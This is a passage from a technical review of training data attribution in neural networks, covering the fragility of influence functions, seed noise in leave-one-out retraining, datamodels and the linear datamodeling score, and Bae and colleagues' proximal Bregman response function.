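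Some of the most damaging evidence comes from preliminary tests in an appendix, where Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples because a larger effect should stand out better from the noise. For a ResNet-18, the correlations between estimated and actual effects across groups of different sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. On Iris, the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones. In Koh and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, by contrast, the estimates had ranked the groups in nearly the right order. Noise from removing a single image cannot explain the poor estimates for the ResNet-18, although removing a large group also strains the method's assumption that the change is small.

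### A small change to the query

Three years earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had used "fragile" for a different problem in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They kept the model and its training data fixed and changed the query. Their setup followed Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish experiment. They trained only the last layer of an Inception network, using 1,000 photographs, to distinguish roses from sunflowers. The network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly.

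Only one of the three factors in the influence score, the query gradient, depends on the query. An attacker can therefore compute the other two once, then work out whether brightening each pixel of the query would raise or lower the scores of chosen training images. Ghorbani and colleagues targeted the three most influential images. They brightened or darkened every pixel of the query by the same small amount, choosing whichever lowered those images' influence. The change was too small for a person to notice, and the predicted label stayed the same.

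Shifting pixel values by 8 on the usual 256-level scale left only two of the five most influential training images in the top five, on average over 200 test images. The influence scores before and after the shift were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the top-ranked images for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network had become even more confident in the sunflower label. Random shifts of about the same size lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

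Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the effect to the large number of inputs combined with the network's nonlinearity. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Suppose the weights are all equal and their squares add up to 1. With 100 inputs, each weight is 0.1, and shifting every input by a small amount r in the direction that changes the sum most changes it by 10r. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 and the sum changes by 100r. Each input changes by the same imperceptible amount in both cases, but the gradient used in the influence score changes ten times as much with 10,000 inputs.

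This experiment does not show that the scores were wrong. Only the last layer was trained, so the loss was convex, and the formula may well have been accurate for both the original photograph and the altered one. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about the maps of important pixels that they also attacked, which can correctly describe a network that is itself very sensitive to its input.

Manipulation of influence scores still matters where people have a reason to attempt it. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrated successful attacks on the influence scores of logistic regression models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang (2024) considered a scheme that pays data providers according to the influence of their data. One attack inflated the payment by 185% to 643% by exploiting the tendency of many attribution methods to rate outliers as influential.

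Small changes to the training data can also reorder the scores. Li, Li and Chen (2025) studied this in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* for TRAK, a related method that works with compressed gradients. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance of the features was more than 100,000 times greater in some directions than in others. TRAK divides by these variances, so a tiny change along a low-variance direction can change the scores greatly. With ordinary distances between examples, Li and colleagues could not guarantee the order of any pair of training examples. They could guarantee 68.7% of pairs with a distance that counts changes along the low-variance directions as larger. This in effect excludes many of the most harmful changes from the guarantee.

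### A different training run

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether influence scores stay similar when a network is retrained. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 images from MNIST, and As from Bs, using about 800 images from a similar collection of letters. They then retrained each network, changing only the initial parameters, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of examples per training step). For each of 200 test images, they correlated the scores from one network with those from another. They inverted the Hessian exactly instead of using the LiSSA approximation.

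The table gives the average Pearson correlations between runs for MNIST.

| Scores compared between runs | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Actual leave-one-out effects | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Gradient products without the inverse Hessian | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Influence scores from one training run barely predicted the scores from another. Agreement was slightly better among the top-ranked examples. When only the initial parameters changed, about 26% of the examples in the top tenth for one run were also in the top tenth for the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

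The influence function differs from the plain gradient product only in the inverse Hessian, so most of the instability must come from that term. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in the damping altered the scores a great deal. Both results fit the formula, in which the flattest directions of the loss can contribute most of the score. But stability alone doesn't make a score useful, because a method that gave every example the same score in every run would be perfectly stable.

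The actual leave-one-out effects were about as unstable as the estimates, so K and Søgaard rejected them as a gold standard for deep networks. The task may have been partly responsible, because the networks classified at least 95% of the images correctly and removing a single training image probably had little effect beyond the noise.

They also argued that an example's influence depends on the rest of the data, even in a convex model. If two nearly identical examples hold a decision boundary in place, removing either one barely moves it, so both would get low leave-one-out scores. Yet removing both can move the boundary a long way.

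K and Søgaard proposed averaging the scores over many training runs. When they compared averages from two sets of 20 networks, most of the methods they tested had become much more consistent, but the averaged influence function scores still had a correlation of about zero between the two sets. They then planted training images with a small visual trigger and a false label, and checked whether they could find them using the averaged scores. With influence functions, they could identify the planted images among the digits but not among the letters.

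In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found similar instability with a smaller change. They trained a network twice on part of MNIST, swapping the first two images of the digit 1 between runs and keeping everything else in the same order. One of these images received a high influence score in the run where it came first and a much lower score in the other.

Other results show more stability. Basu and colleagues found that, for their two smallest image networks, the correlation between scores and retraining varied little with the initial parameters. This is compatible with K and Søgaard's result, since each run's scores could predict the retraining of that run's network even if the runs disagreed with each other. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for data attribution, reports that linear datamodeling scores also varied little over five training seeds, except for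 methods that scored near zero. This is stronger evidence that runs can agree on real effects of the training data, because the attribution scores from different runs had to predict the same set of retrained models.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Influence rankings scored 0.85 for stability across seeds and checkpoints, and 0.91 when the researchers grouped the training examples by the process that had generated them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the influence of whole domains of text in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The broad patterns held across different initial parameters and data orders, except in one run where training had gone wrong. The near-zero correlations that K and Søgaard measured are therefore not a general property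 of attribution in neural networks, although scores for groups and domains appear steadier than scores for single examples.

### The list of criticisms

Many readers took the 2020 paper as evidence against the whole method. Roger (2023) wrote in *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that Basu and colleagues had shown influence functions to be a "terrible approximation" of leave-one-out effects in neural networks. In a later comment, Roger pointed to evidence that a newer version of the method does predict the results of retraining on random halves of the data. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, still repeats the conclusion that the estimates are often "brittle and unreliable", but notes that others have defended them.

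The objections differ in kind, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched:

- The formula has the wrong target. Basu and colleagues noted that retraining a deep network can lead to quite different parameters, and K and Søgaard rejected the leave-one-out effect as a standard for such networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates answer a different question.
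- The models have not converged. Basu and colleagues raised this for ImageNet, and Bae and colleagues treated it as a separate source of mismatch.
- The solver adds error. Basu and colleagues measured this on Iris and found that it grew with depth. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes it as still underexplored.
- The ground truth is noisy. Basu and colleagues found this on ImageNet, K and Søgaard found it in small networks, and Epifano and colleagues criticised the short retraining.
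- The accuracy depends on the settings and the query. Basu and colleagues showed this for weight decay, architecture and the choice of test image. K and Søgaard showed that the scores themselves change with the damping, the initial parameters, the data order and the batch size.
- The estimates fail for groups. Koh and colleagues found large errors in size but a nearly correct order in convex models, while Basu and colleagues found that even the correlation was poor in deep networks.
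- The top-ranked examples may not be relevant. Basu and colleagues found an African elephant and an iguana among the 25 top-ranked training images for the kit fox, alongside plausible matches such as a red wolf and a dingo. K and Søgaard warned against judging relevance by whether an example has the same label as the query, since examples of one class can also teach a model to recognise the other.

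## Whether retraining without one example is a fair test

Retraining a logistic regression model without one example gives that example's true effect, because training always ends at the same minimum. In a deep network this claim needs qualifying, because retraining on exactly the same data also changes the prediction. The case against influence functions in deep networks depends on the claim, because the evidence that the influence estimates are wrong is that they disagree with retraining.

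### How many runs a single effect takes

The random seed of a training run fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. Suppose that removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. If someone trains one model with the example and one without it, using different seeds, the two losses will typically differ by about 0.07 because of the seeds alone, 70 times the effect of removing the example.

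Averaging helps, but slowly. With N runs in each arm of the comparison, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/N). To estimate the effect to within half its size, the standard error has to come down to 0.0005, which gives

N = 2 × (0.05 / 0.0005)² = 20,000

Estimating one example's effect by retraining takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Even then, the estimate is off by more than half the effect about a third of the time. Getting within that margin 95% of the time would take roughly four times as many runs.

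The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the effects of 100 such examples add up to 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 is enough, which takes two runs with the examples and two without them.

Noise of this size also limits the correlations that a validation experiment can find. Suppose an experimenter retrains once without each of 40 examples and the true effects differ by about 0.001. The full-data model is the same in every comparison, so its noise doesn't affect the correlation, but each retrained model still has noise of 0.05. Even a method that predicted every true effect exactly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured effects, so the experimenter couldn't use a low correlation to tell it from a useless method.

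Warm starts, which begin retraining from the original model's weights, reduce the noise because the two models share most of their training history. But the extra training can itself change the loss. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues saw it shift one test loss by 0.679. A shift common to all the retrained models would not affect a correlation, but one that varied from run to run would.

### Noise in measured effects

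In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how far noise dominates the real effects of leaving out one training example. They used two datasets small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then computed a p-value for each pair, the probability that noise alone would produce an average effect at least as large as the one they measured.

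The table gives the average p-values for a small convolutional network with two layers.

| Dataset | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out effects | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Digits | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

Each image has far more weight in a training set of 150 than in a normal dataset, yet varying the initial parameters still hid most of the effects of leaving one out. Fixing the initial parameters made the effects on the digits much clearer. Larger models were noisier. With only the data order and checkpoint varying, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects on the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when Nguyen and colleagues added a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer in which they trained only a small set of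 added parameters.

These averages are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so 0.692 suggests that the test's assumptions don't quite hold. One likely reason is that five checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The averages also cover every pair, and most training images probably have little to do with most test images.

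A few pairs did have effects that stood out from the noise, and such pairs appeared in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for these pairs, but finding them takes repeated training.

Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the influence scores over runs and compared them with the averaged leave-one-out effects. The two did not correlate on the digits when the initial parameters varied. But ten runs per condition leave a standard error of nearly half the spread between seeds, so this comparison could have detected only large effects. The influence scores did correlate with the change in test loss after one additional training step on the example. This suggests that they measure something about the network near its present parameters, even if they don't measure the result of a new training run.

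Epifano and colleagues criticize the validation procedure, doubting the short retraining and objecting to rank correlation, the usual measure. In one comparison, a small network trained on the Iris flower data and a larger one trained on MNIST both had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The Iris estimates followed the true changes closely except in scale, while many of the MNIST estimates were far off. Rank correlation can therefore also make the estimates look better than they are.

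They also point out that removing one example changes its weight by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST. They suspect that a first-order approximation is not precise enough to capture such small changes. But the derivation implies the opposite, because in a well-behaved model the relative error of the approximation shrinks as n grows. The effect does become harder to measure, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the noise from random seeds need not shrink with it.

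Epifano and colleagues conclude from these flaws in the test that there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. That conclusion is too strong for experiments that remove groups of examples, where noise is a smaller problem. If the test is invalid, a high correlation in it is also no evidence that the explanations are accurate.

### When effects add up

The effect of removing a group of training examples is easier to measure than the effect of removing one. The standard estimate of the group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores, because the same inverse Hessian multiplies every training gradient. But the true effect of removing the group need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

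Retraining without one example can understate the influence of redundant examples. As K and Søgaard pointed out, removing either of two nearly identical examples can have almost no effect, even when removing both has a large one. Complementary examples cause the opposite error. If an answer depends on three facts in three documents, removing any one document loses the answer, so adding up the three effects counts the same loss three times.

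Koh and colleagues derived how far the sum goes wrong in the simplest case of redundancy, where someone removes k identical copies of an example from a model such as logistic regression. To a close approximation,

actual effect = summed estimate / (1 − kv)

Here v is the leverage of one copy, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. If v = 0.01, the actual effect of removing one copy is 1.01 times the estimate. This ratio rises to 2 for 50 copies and 10 for 90. As with a single deleted point, the estimate is too small because the formula still includes the curvature from the removed data.

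This also explains when influence scores rank groups in the wrong order. Two groups with the same summed score can have very different actual effects if removing one leaves plenty of similar data and removing the other leaves almost none. Koh and colleagues used this to construct datasets on which estimated and actual effects hardly correlate, and others on which they can have opposite signs.

On real data, Koh and colleagues found that the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples had high rank correlations with the actual effects but were too small. This also held for groups that had not been constructed for the test. For groups of sentence pairs written by the same crowdworker, the rank correlation between the predictions and the results of retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. Recomputing the curvature after each removal and taking a single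 step towards the new minimum gave nearly the right size in most tests, so most of the error in these models came from the outdated curvature. The models were all convex, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern extends to neural networks.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the next term of the expansion. If p is the fraction of the data in the group, they divide the usual estimate by 1 − p and add a correction that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from the whole dataset's. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, every observation has the same curvature, so the correction is zero and dividing by 1 − p gives the exact change.

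In logistic regression on MNIST, the second-order estimate raised the correlation with retraining by more than 55% over the first-order estimate when half the training images were removed. For a network with two hidden layers, neither estimate correlated significantly with retraining, and both underestimated the effects. Seed noise is a less plausible explanation here than it is for single images, because removing a large group should change the network noticeably.

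Later methods do better on neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples that depends on how closely their effects on the query align. In all six combinations of dataset and model they tested, including a ResNet-9, their method tracked the effects of retraining without a group of examples substantially better than the plain sum did. When they used it to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. In the same setting, selection by ordinary influence scores did worse than choosing at random.

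A group's sum can also hide disagreement within the group. A total near zero may mean that no member matters, or that large positive and negative effects cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split each group into two clusters and weighted their contributions separately. For groups of 30% of the dog and fish photographs, this raised R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, to 0.945, compared with 0.891 from rescaling the whole sum by a single factor. Their reference was the original model, adjusted under a penalty for moving away from its present predictions and parameters. This removes the seed noise but does not measure the effect of retraining without the group.

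### Predicting the results of random subsets

One can also measure the effects of training examples directly from many retrained models, instead of correcting a formula. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and recorded each network's margin on a query, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear regression, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from a list of ones and zeros marking which training examples were in the subset. Each weight in the regression estimates the effect of one training example on the margin.

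Training on random subsets uses runs far more efficiently than leave-one-out retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds per network on one graphics processor. Each of the 50,000 training images was in the training set for about half of the networks, so every run provided information about every image. Testing the images one by one with 20,000 runs each would take a billion runs.

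On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of retrained networks. A sum of effects can therefore predict the outcome of training a deep network very well, at least on average over seeds and for subsets of this kind. The weights also predicted the results of removing chosen groups of training images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the networks misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4% of the data.

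Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the same idea into the linear datamodeling score, the test that Wang and colleagues later used to compare damping values. For m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of equal size, write f(q, Sⱼ) for the output of the model retrained on Sⱼ, and g(q, Sⱼ) for the sum of the method's scores over the examples in Sⱼ. The linear datamodeling score for the query q is

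LDS(q) = ρ( [f(q, S₁), …, f(q, Sₘ)], [g(q, S₁), …, g(q, Sₘ)] )

where ρ is the rank correlation. The result for a method is the average over many queries, and Park and colleagues found 100 to 500 retrained models sufficient. The output must be one that rises as the prediction improves, such as the margin, if positive scores mark helpful examples.

A datamodel is almost bound to do well on this test, because Ilyas and colleagues fit it to data of the same kind. Park and colleagues therefore treat it as an "oracle" and compare it with methods that need less computation. The influence estimators then available scored far below it on image and language tasks, while Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, could match it with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence functions as people computed them at the time thus did poorly even on the fairer test. Seed noise cannot be the whole explanation,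 because other methods scored well against the same retrained models.

### What a score of 0.3 or 0.6 means

Suppose someone draws two random subsets of the training data and uses the attribution scores to guess which one would produce a model with the better output on the query. Blind guessing would be right half the time. If the outputs and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a linear datamodeling score of 0.3 means the guess is right about 60% of the time, and a score of 0.6 means it is right about 71% of the time.

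Whether a score of 0.6 is good depends on the noise in the retrained models. If differences between seeds account for half of the variation in the outputs, even perfect attribution would score only about 0.7, so 0.6 would be close to the maximum. Training several models per subset and averaging their outputs raises that maximum. Averaging also fits the target used in *Daunce* (2025), a paper on attribution through uncertainty estimates, which is the expected output over the randomness of training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* and predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data.

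It is reasonable to compare scores of 0.3 and 0.6 when they come from the same model, data, subset size and number of runs per subset, but risky to compare scores across papers. An average score can also hide large differences between queries. With 100 subsets, a score of 0.3 for a single query has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Because the score is a correlation, a high value does not show that the predicted effects are the right size.

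### From random subsets to one prediction

Someone who asks for an explanation usually wants to know which few examples were responsible, and the linear datamodeling score is not very sensitive to mistakes about those few. For example, a model might have 10,000 training examples, of which 9,999 have small effects of equal size, some positive and some negative, and one has an effect ten times as large. An attribution method that gets all the small effects right but gives the large one the wrong sign still scores about 0.98 without noise, because the large effect accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the output across random halves of the data. Yet the method would label the most important example harmful when it was helpful, or the reverse.

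The size of the subsets also affects which examples get credit. If the training data contains two duplicates, either of which is enough for a correct prediction, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In a random half of the data, the other duplicate is missing about half the time, so a datamodel gives each a weight of about one half. These weights correctly predict the effect of removing both, which the leave-one-out effects miss, but wrongly predict that removing only one from the full dataset would matter. The methods disagree because they define an example's effect differently, not because either measures it incorrectly.

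In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give a case in which no set of individual scores can correctly predict which training subsets succeed. Four groups of training data form two pairs, and the model succeeds only if its training data include at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups should get the same score, so every subset of two groups gets the same predicted output, although four of the six such subsets succeed and two fail. Because the predictions are identical, their rank correlation with the actual results is undefined, even though the scores are as good as individual scores can be.

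Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained networks with an arithmetic task in which a model has to combine several learned steps. They designed the task to have strong interactions, with some training groups redundant and others complementary. With eight groups, one datamodel that allows interactions reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when it predicted the outputs directly, but 0.386 when they reduced it to one score per group and added the scores. When they fine-tuned on factual associations instead, allowing interactions raised R² on unseen subsets from 0.579 to 0.668, so the simple sum already captured most of what their datamodel could predict.

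Retraining tests also replace the parameters of the model being explained with new ones. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe the class of models a training procedure might produce, not a specific one. That suits a developer deciding what data to train on next, but an engineer who wants to know why a particular spam filter let a message through is asking about a single set of trained parameters.

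## The question that influence estimates do answer

An influence function starts from one set of trained parameters and estimates a small change to it, while retraining produces a new set. Bae and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two procedures solve different problems, and that this explains most of the disagreement between their results. They divided the disagreement into five parts, of which only two are errors in the usual sense, and both were small.

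Their motive was partly practical. Researchers who distrusted retraining as a standard had fallen back on indirect tests, such as checking whether influence scores find mislabelled data. These tests don't provide a correct value to compare a score against, so a developer who improves the solver for the inverse-Hessian-vector product can't tell from them how much more accurate the estimates have become.

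### From retraining to the formula in five steps

Bae and colleagues arranged six procedures in a sequence that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with the influence formula. Each procedure changes one thing about the previous one, and the five differences between consecutive procedures are the five parts.

The first is the warm-start gap. If the training loss is shaped like a long trough with a level floor, the parameters are like a ball that rolls down the side and stops somewhere on the floor. Removing a training example changes the trough's shape slightly. A ball already resting on the floor moves a little (a warm start), but a ball released again from the original starting point may stop far away from it (a cold start). If the loss is shaped like a bowl, both balls end at the same lowest point, so logistic regression with regularisation has no warm-start gap.

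Damping creates the proximity gap by penalizing movement of the parameters away from their trained values. The penalty has little effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, but it keeps the parameters from moving far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Earlier work on quadratic losses had found that stopping training early has a similar effect, so Bae and colleagues suggest thinking of damping as a limit on the number of retraining steps.

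The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before the parameters have converged. Suppose the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops training when its parameter is 3, before it reaches 4. Further training without the observation 3 moves the parameter to 4.33, a change of 1.33. Further training on all four numbers would have moved it by 1 anyway, so only 0.33 comes from the removal. Bae and colleagues show the same effect with a half-trained classifier. Retraining without one point in a corner shifts the decision boundary everywhere, while the influence estimate changes it only near that point.

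The next source of error is linearisation. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the rate of change at the trained parameters, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

The remaining error comes from the solver, because LiSSA and conjugate gradients only approximate the inverse. Stopping LiSSA early has roughly the same effect as extra damping. For a curvature of 0.01, a hundred terms of its series give the same result as exact inversion with additional damping of about 0.006.

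Bae and colleagues reserve "error" for linearisation and the solver, where an approximation falls short of its target. The three gaps compare exact solutions to different problems. This distinction is most convincing for non-convergence, since someone asking about one example does not want the effect of longer training included. It is less convincing for the warm start, because someone who wants to know how a model would have turned out had it never seen a document is asking about training from scratch, and for them the gap is an error.

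### The proximal Bregman response function

To describe what the estimates do approximate, Bae and colleagues defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise the following objective, as a function of the extra weight ε on the example z:

(1/n) [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] + ε L(z, θ) + (δ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

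The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they are now. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example i has moved. If y is the new output, yˢ the output at θˢ, and ℓ the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ(θ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ℓ′(yˢ)(y − yˢ)

This is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at yˢ. If ℓ is convex, as the usual losses are, the height is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared error ½(y − t)², the target t cancels and leaves ½(y − yˢ)², so the model's own prediction replaces the label. If a spam filter gives a spam email an 80% probability of being spam, ordinary training would push that figure towards 100%, but this term holds it at 80%.

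The second term changes the weight of the chosen example, and ε = −1/n corresponds to removing it. The third term penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values, and the damping constant δ sets the strength of that penalty.

When ε is zero, only the other two terms remain. Both are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the trained parameters minimize this objective no matter how early training stopped. The original derivation had to assume that the trained parameters minimize the training loss.

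To get from the PBRF to the influence formula, write Δ = θ − θˢ and assume that Δ is small. The output on example i then changes by approximately JᵢΔ, where Jᵢ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If hᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, then Dᵢ ≈ ½hᵢ(JᵢΔ)². Averaging over the examples gives ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the average of JᵢᵀhᵢJᵢ. (With several outputs, hᵢ becomes a matrix and the rest is unchanged.) Replacing the loss on z by its straight-line approximation leaves

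½ΔᵀGΔ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀΔ + (δ/2) ΔᵀΔ

plus a constant. Setting the gradient to zero gives (G + δI)Δ = −ε∇L(z, θˢ), and so

Δ = −ε (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

This is the influence formula with G + δI in place of the Hessian. It solves the linearised problem exactly, so the only remaining errors come from the linearisation and the solver.

The matrix G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature that comes from the loss but leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For a network with one parameter θ, output θ², a target of 1 and the loss ½(θ² − 1)², the second derivative is 4θ² + 2(θ² − 1), and G keeps only 4θ². At θ = 0.5, the two terms are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5 while the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At θ = 1, where the network fits the target exactly, the true curvature and the Gauss-Newton value are both 4.

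Because G has no negative curvature, any positive damping δ makes G + δI invertible and avoids the wrong signs that damping the ordinary Hessian can leave or create. But the score still depends heavily on δ in directions with almost no curvature.

### The experiments

Bae and colleagues trained each model, chose 20 training examples at random and removed them one at a time. For each removal they ran every procedure in the chain. To limit noise, the cold start used the original run's initial parameters and, at first, its data order. The other retraining procedures started from the trained parameters and ran for half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. The researchers measured each gap or error as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data.

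The table gives results for five of the models. The multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers, trained here on small pictures of clothing. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

| Model | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
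|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the models have different numbers and kinds of outputs. Within each neural network's row, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors. This pattern is weakest for the transformer, the only language model in the study. Its two errors make up about 5% of the total, and its linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap.

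This measure gives small errors partly because the PBRF and its linearised version both stay near the original network, so they must be near each other. Even a method that predicted no change might have a small error. The correlations between predicted and measured changes in a query's loss are therefore more informative. Bae and colleagues computed them for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, using randomly chosen test images.

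| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The same estimates that failed to predict retraining predicted the PBRF well in all five networks. Even with only 20 removals, the 95% confidence interval for ResNet-20's correlation runs from about 0.57 to 0.92 for the PBRF and from −0.37 to 0.51 for the cold start, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. LeNet's rank correlation is much lower than its ordinary correlation, which suggests a few large effects account for most of the agreement.

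The −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron is only weak evidence that the scores pointed the wrong way. The corresponding rank correlation was 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme values produced the −0.55, and an appendix gives −0.10 for the same kind of network and data. Noise probably also weakened the correlations with retraining, because randomly chosen examples mostly have tiny effects that retraining noise can hide. Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues had instead removed the examples with the highest scores. Comparing the scores with the PBRF changes the question and also removes much of the noise, and the table can't separate these two effects.

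In another appendix experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the trained model, once on all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction cancels the effect of longer training, and both runs use the ordinary loss, with no penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. On four datasets, the influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with these differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for plain warm-start retraining. The estimates therefore predict something about ordinary training, once the experimenter corrects for the model not having converged.

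### Width, depth and weight decay

Basu and colleagues had blamed the poor estimates on network width and depth. Bae and colleagues varied both in a multilayer perceptron on MNIST. The linearisation error fell as width increased from 16 to 8,192 units per layer, which fits earlier findings that very wide networks behave almost like linear models. Across networks of 1 to 15 layers, they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts.

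These findings contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Basu and colleagues measured how well the estimates predicted retraining, and a wider network can have a smaller linearisation error while its retrained versions still end up far apart. Depth might also matter more in the large image networks they tested than in a perceptron. But Epifano and colleagues had found no significant effect of width or depth when they replicated the Iris experiment, so the original trends on small networks now have little support.

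The two groups agree about weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, because it makes the training loss more bowl-shaped. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap.

Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. The close match with the PBRF therefore applies to single examples and doesn't address the criticism that the estimates fail for large groups.

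### Whether this makes the method sound

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile and give accurate answers to a different question. The main strength of their argument is that it supplies a definite target, the PBRF. This exists for any network with a convex loss and positive damping, at any stage of training, and researchers can compute it directly to check an estimate. They first did so to validate the faster approximations that made influence estimates feasible for large language models, and recently Choi and colleagues used it to test corrections for groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the PBRF as a classical way to define influence without the unrealistic assumptions.

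However, the PBRF was easy for influence functions to approximate, because its linearised form is exactly the influence formula. A high correlation therefore shows only that the change was small enough for a linear approximation to hold and that the solver worked. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) objects that Bae and colleagues tailored the PBRF to be close to influence functions. Researchers train models on the PBRF objective only in validation experiments.

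The question also depends on the choice of δ. Each value defines a different PBRF, and the definition doesn't determine which one a user should care about. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most models and 0.01 for the transformer. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note in *Steering by Influence* that as δ grows without limit, the ranking becomes one of plain gradient similarity. Two estimates with different values of δ can therefore each match their own PBRF almost perfectly and still rank the examples differently.

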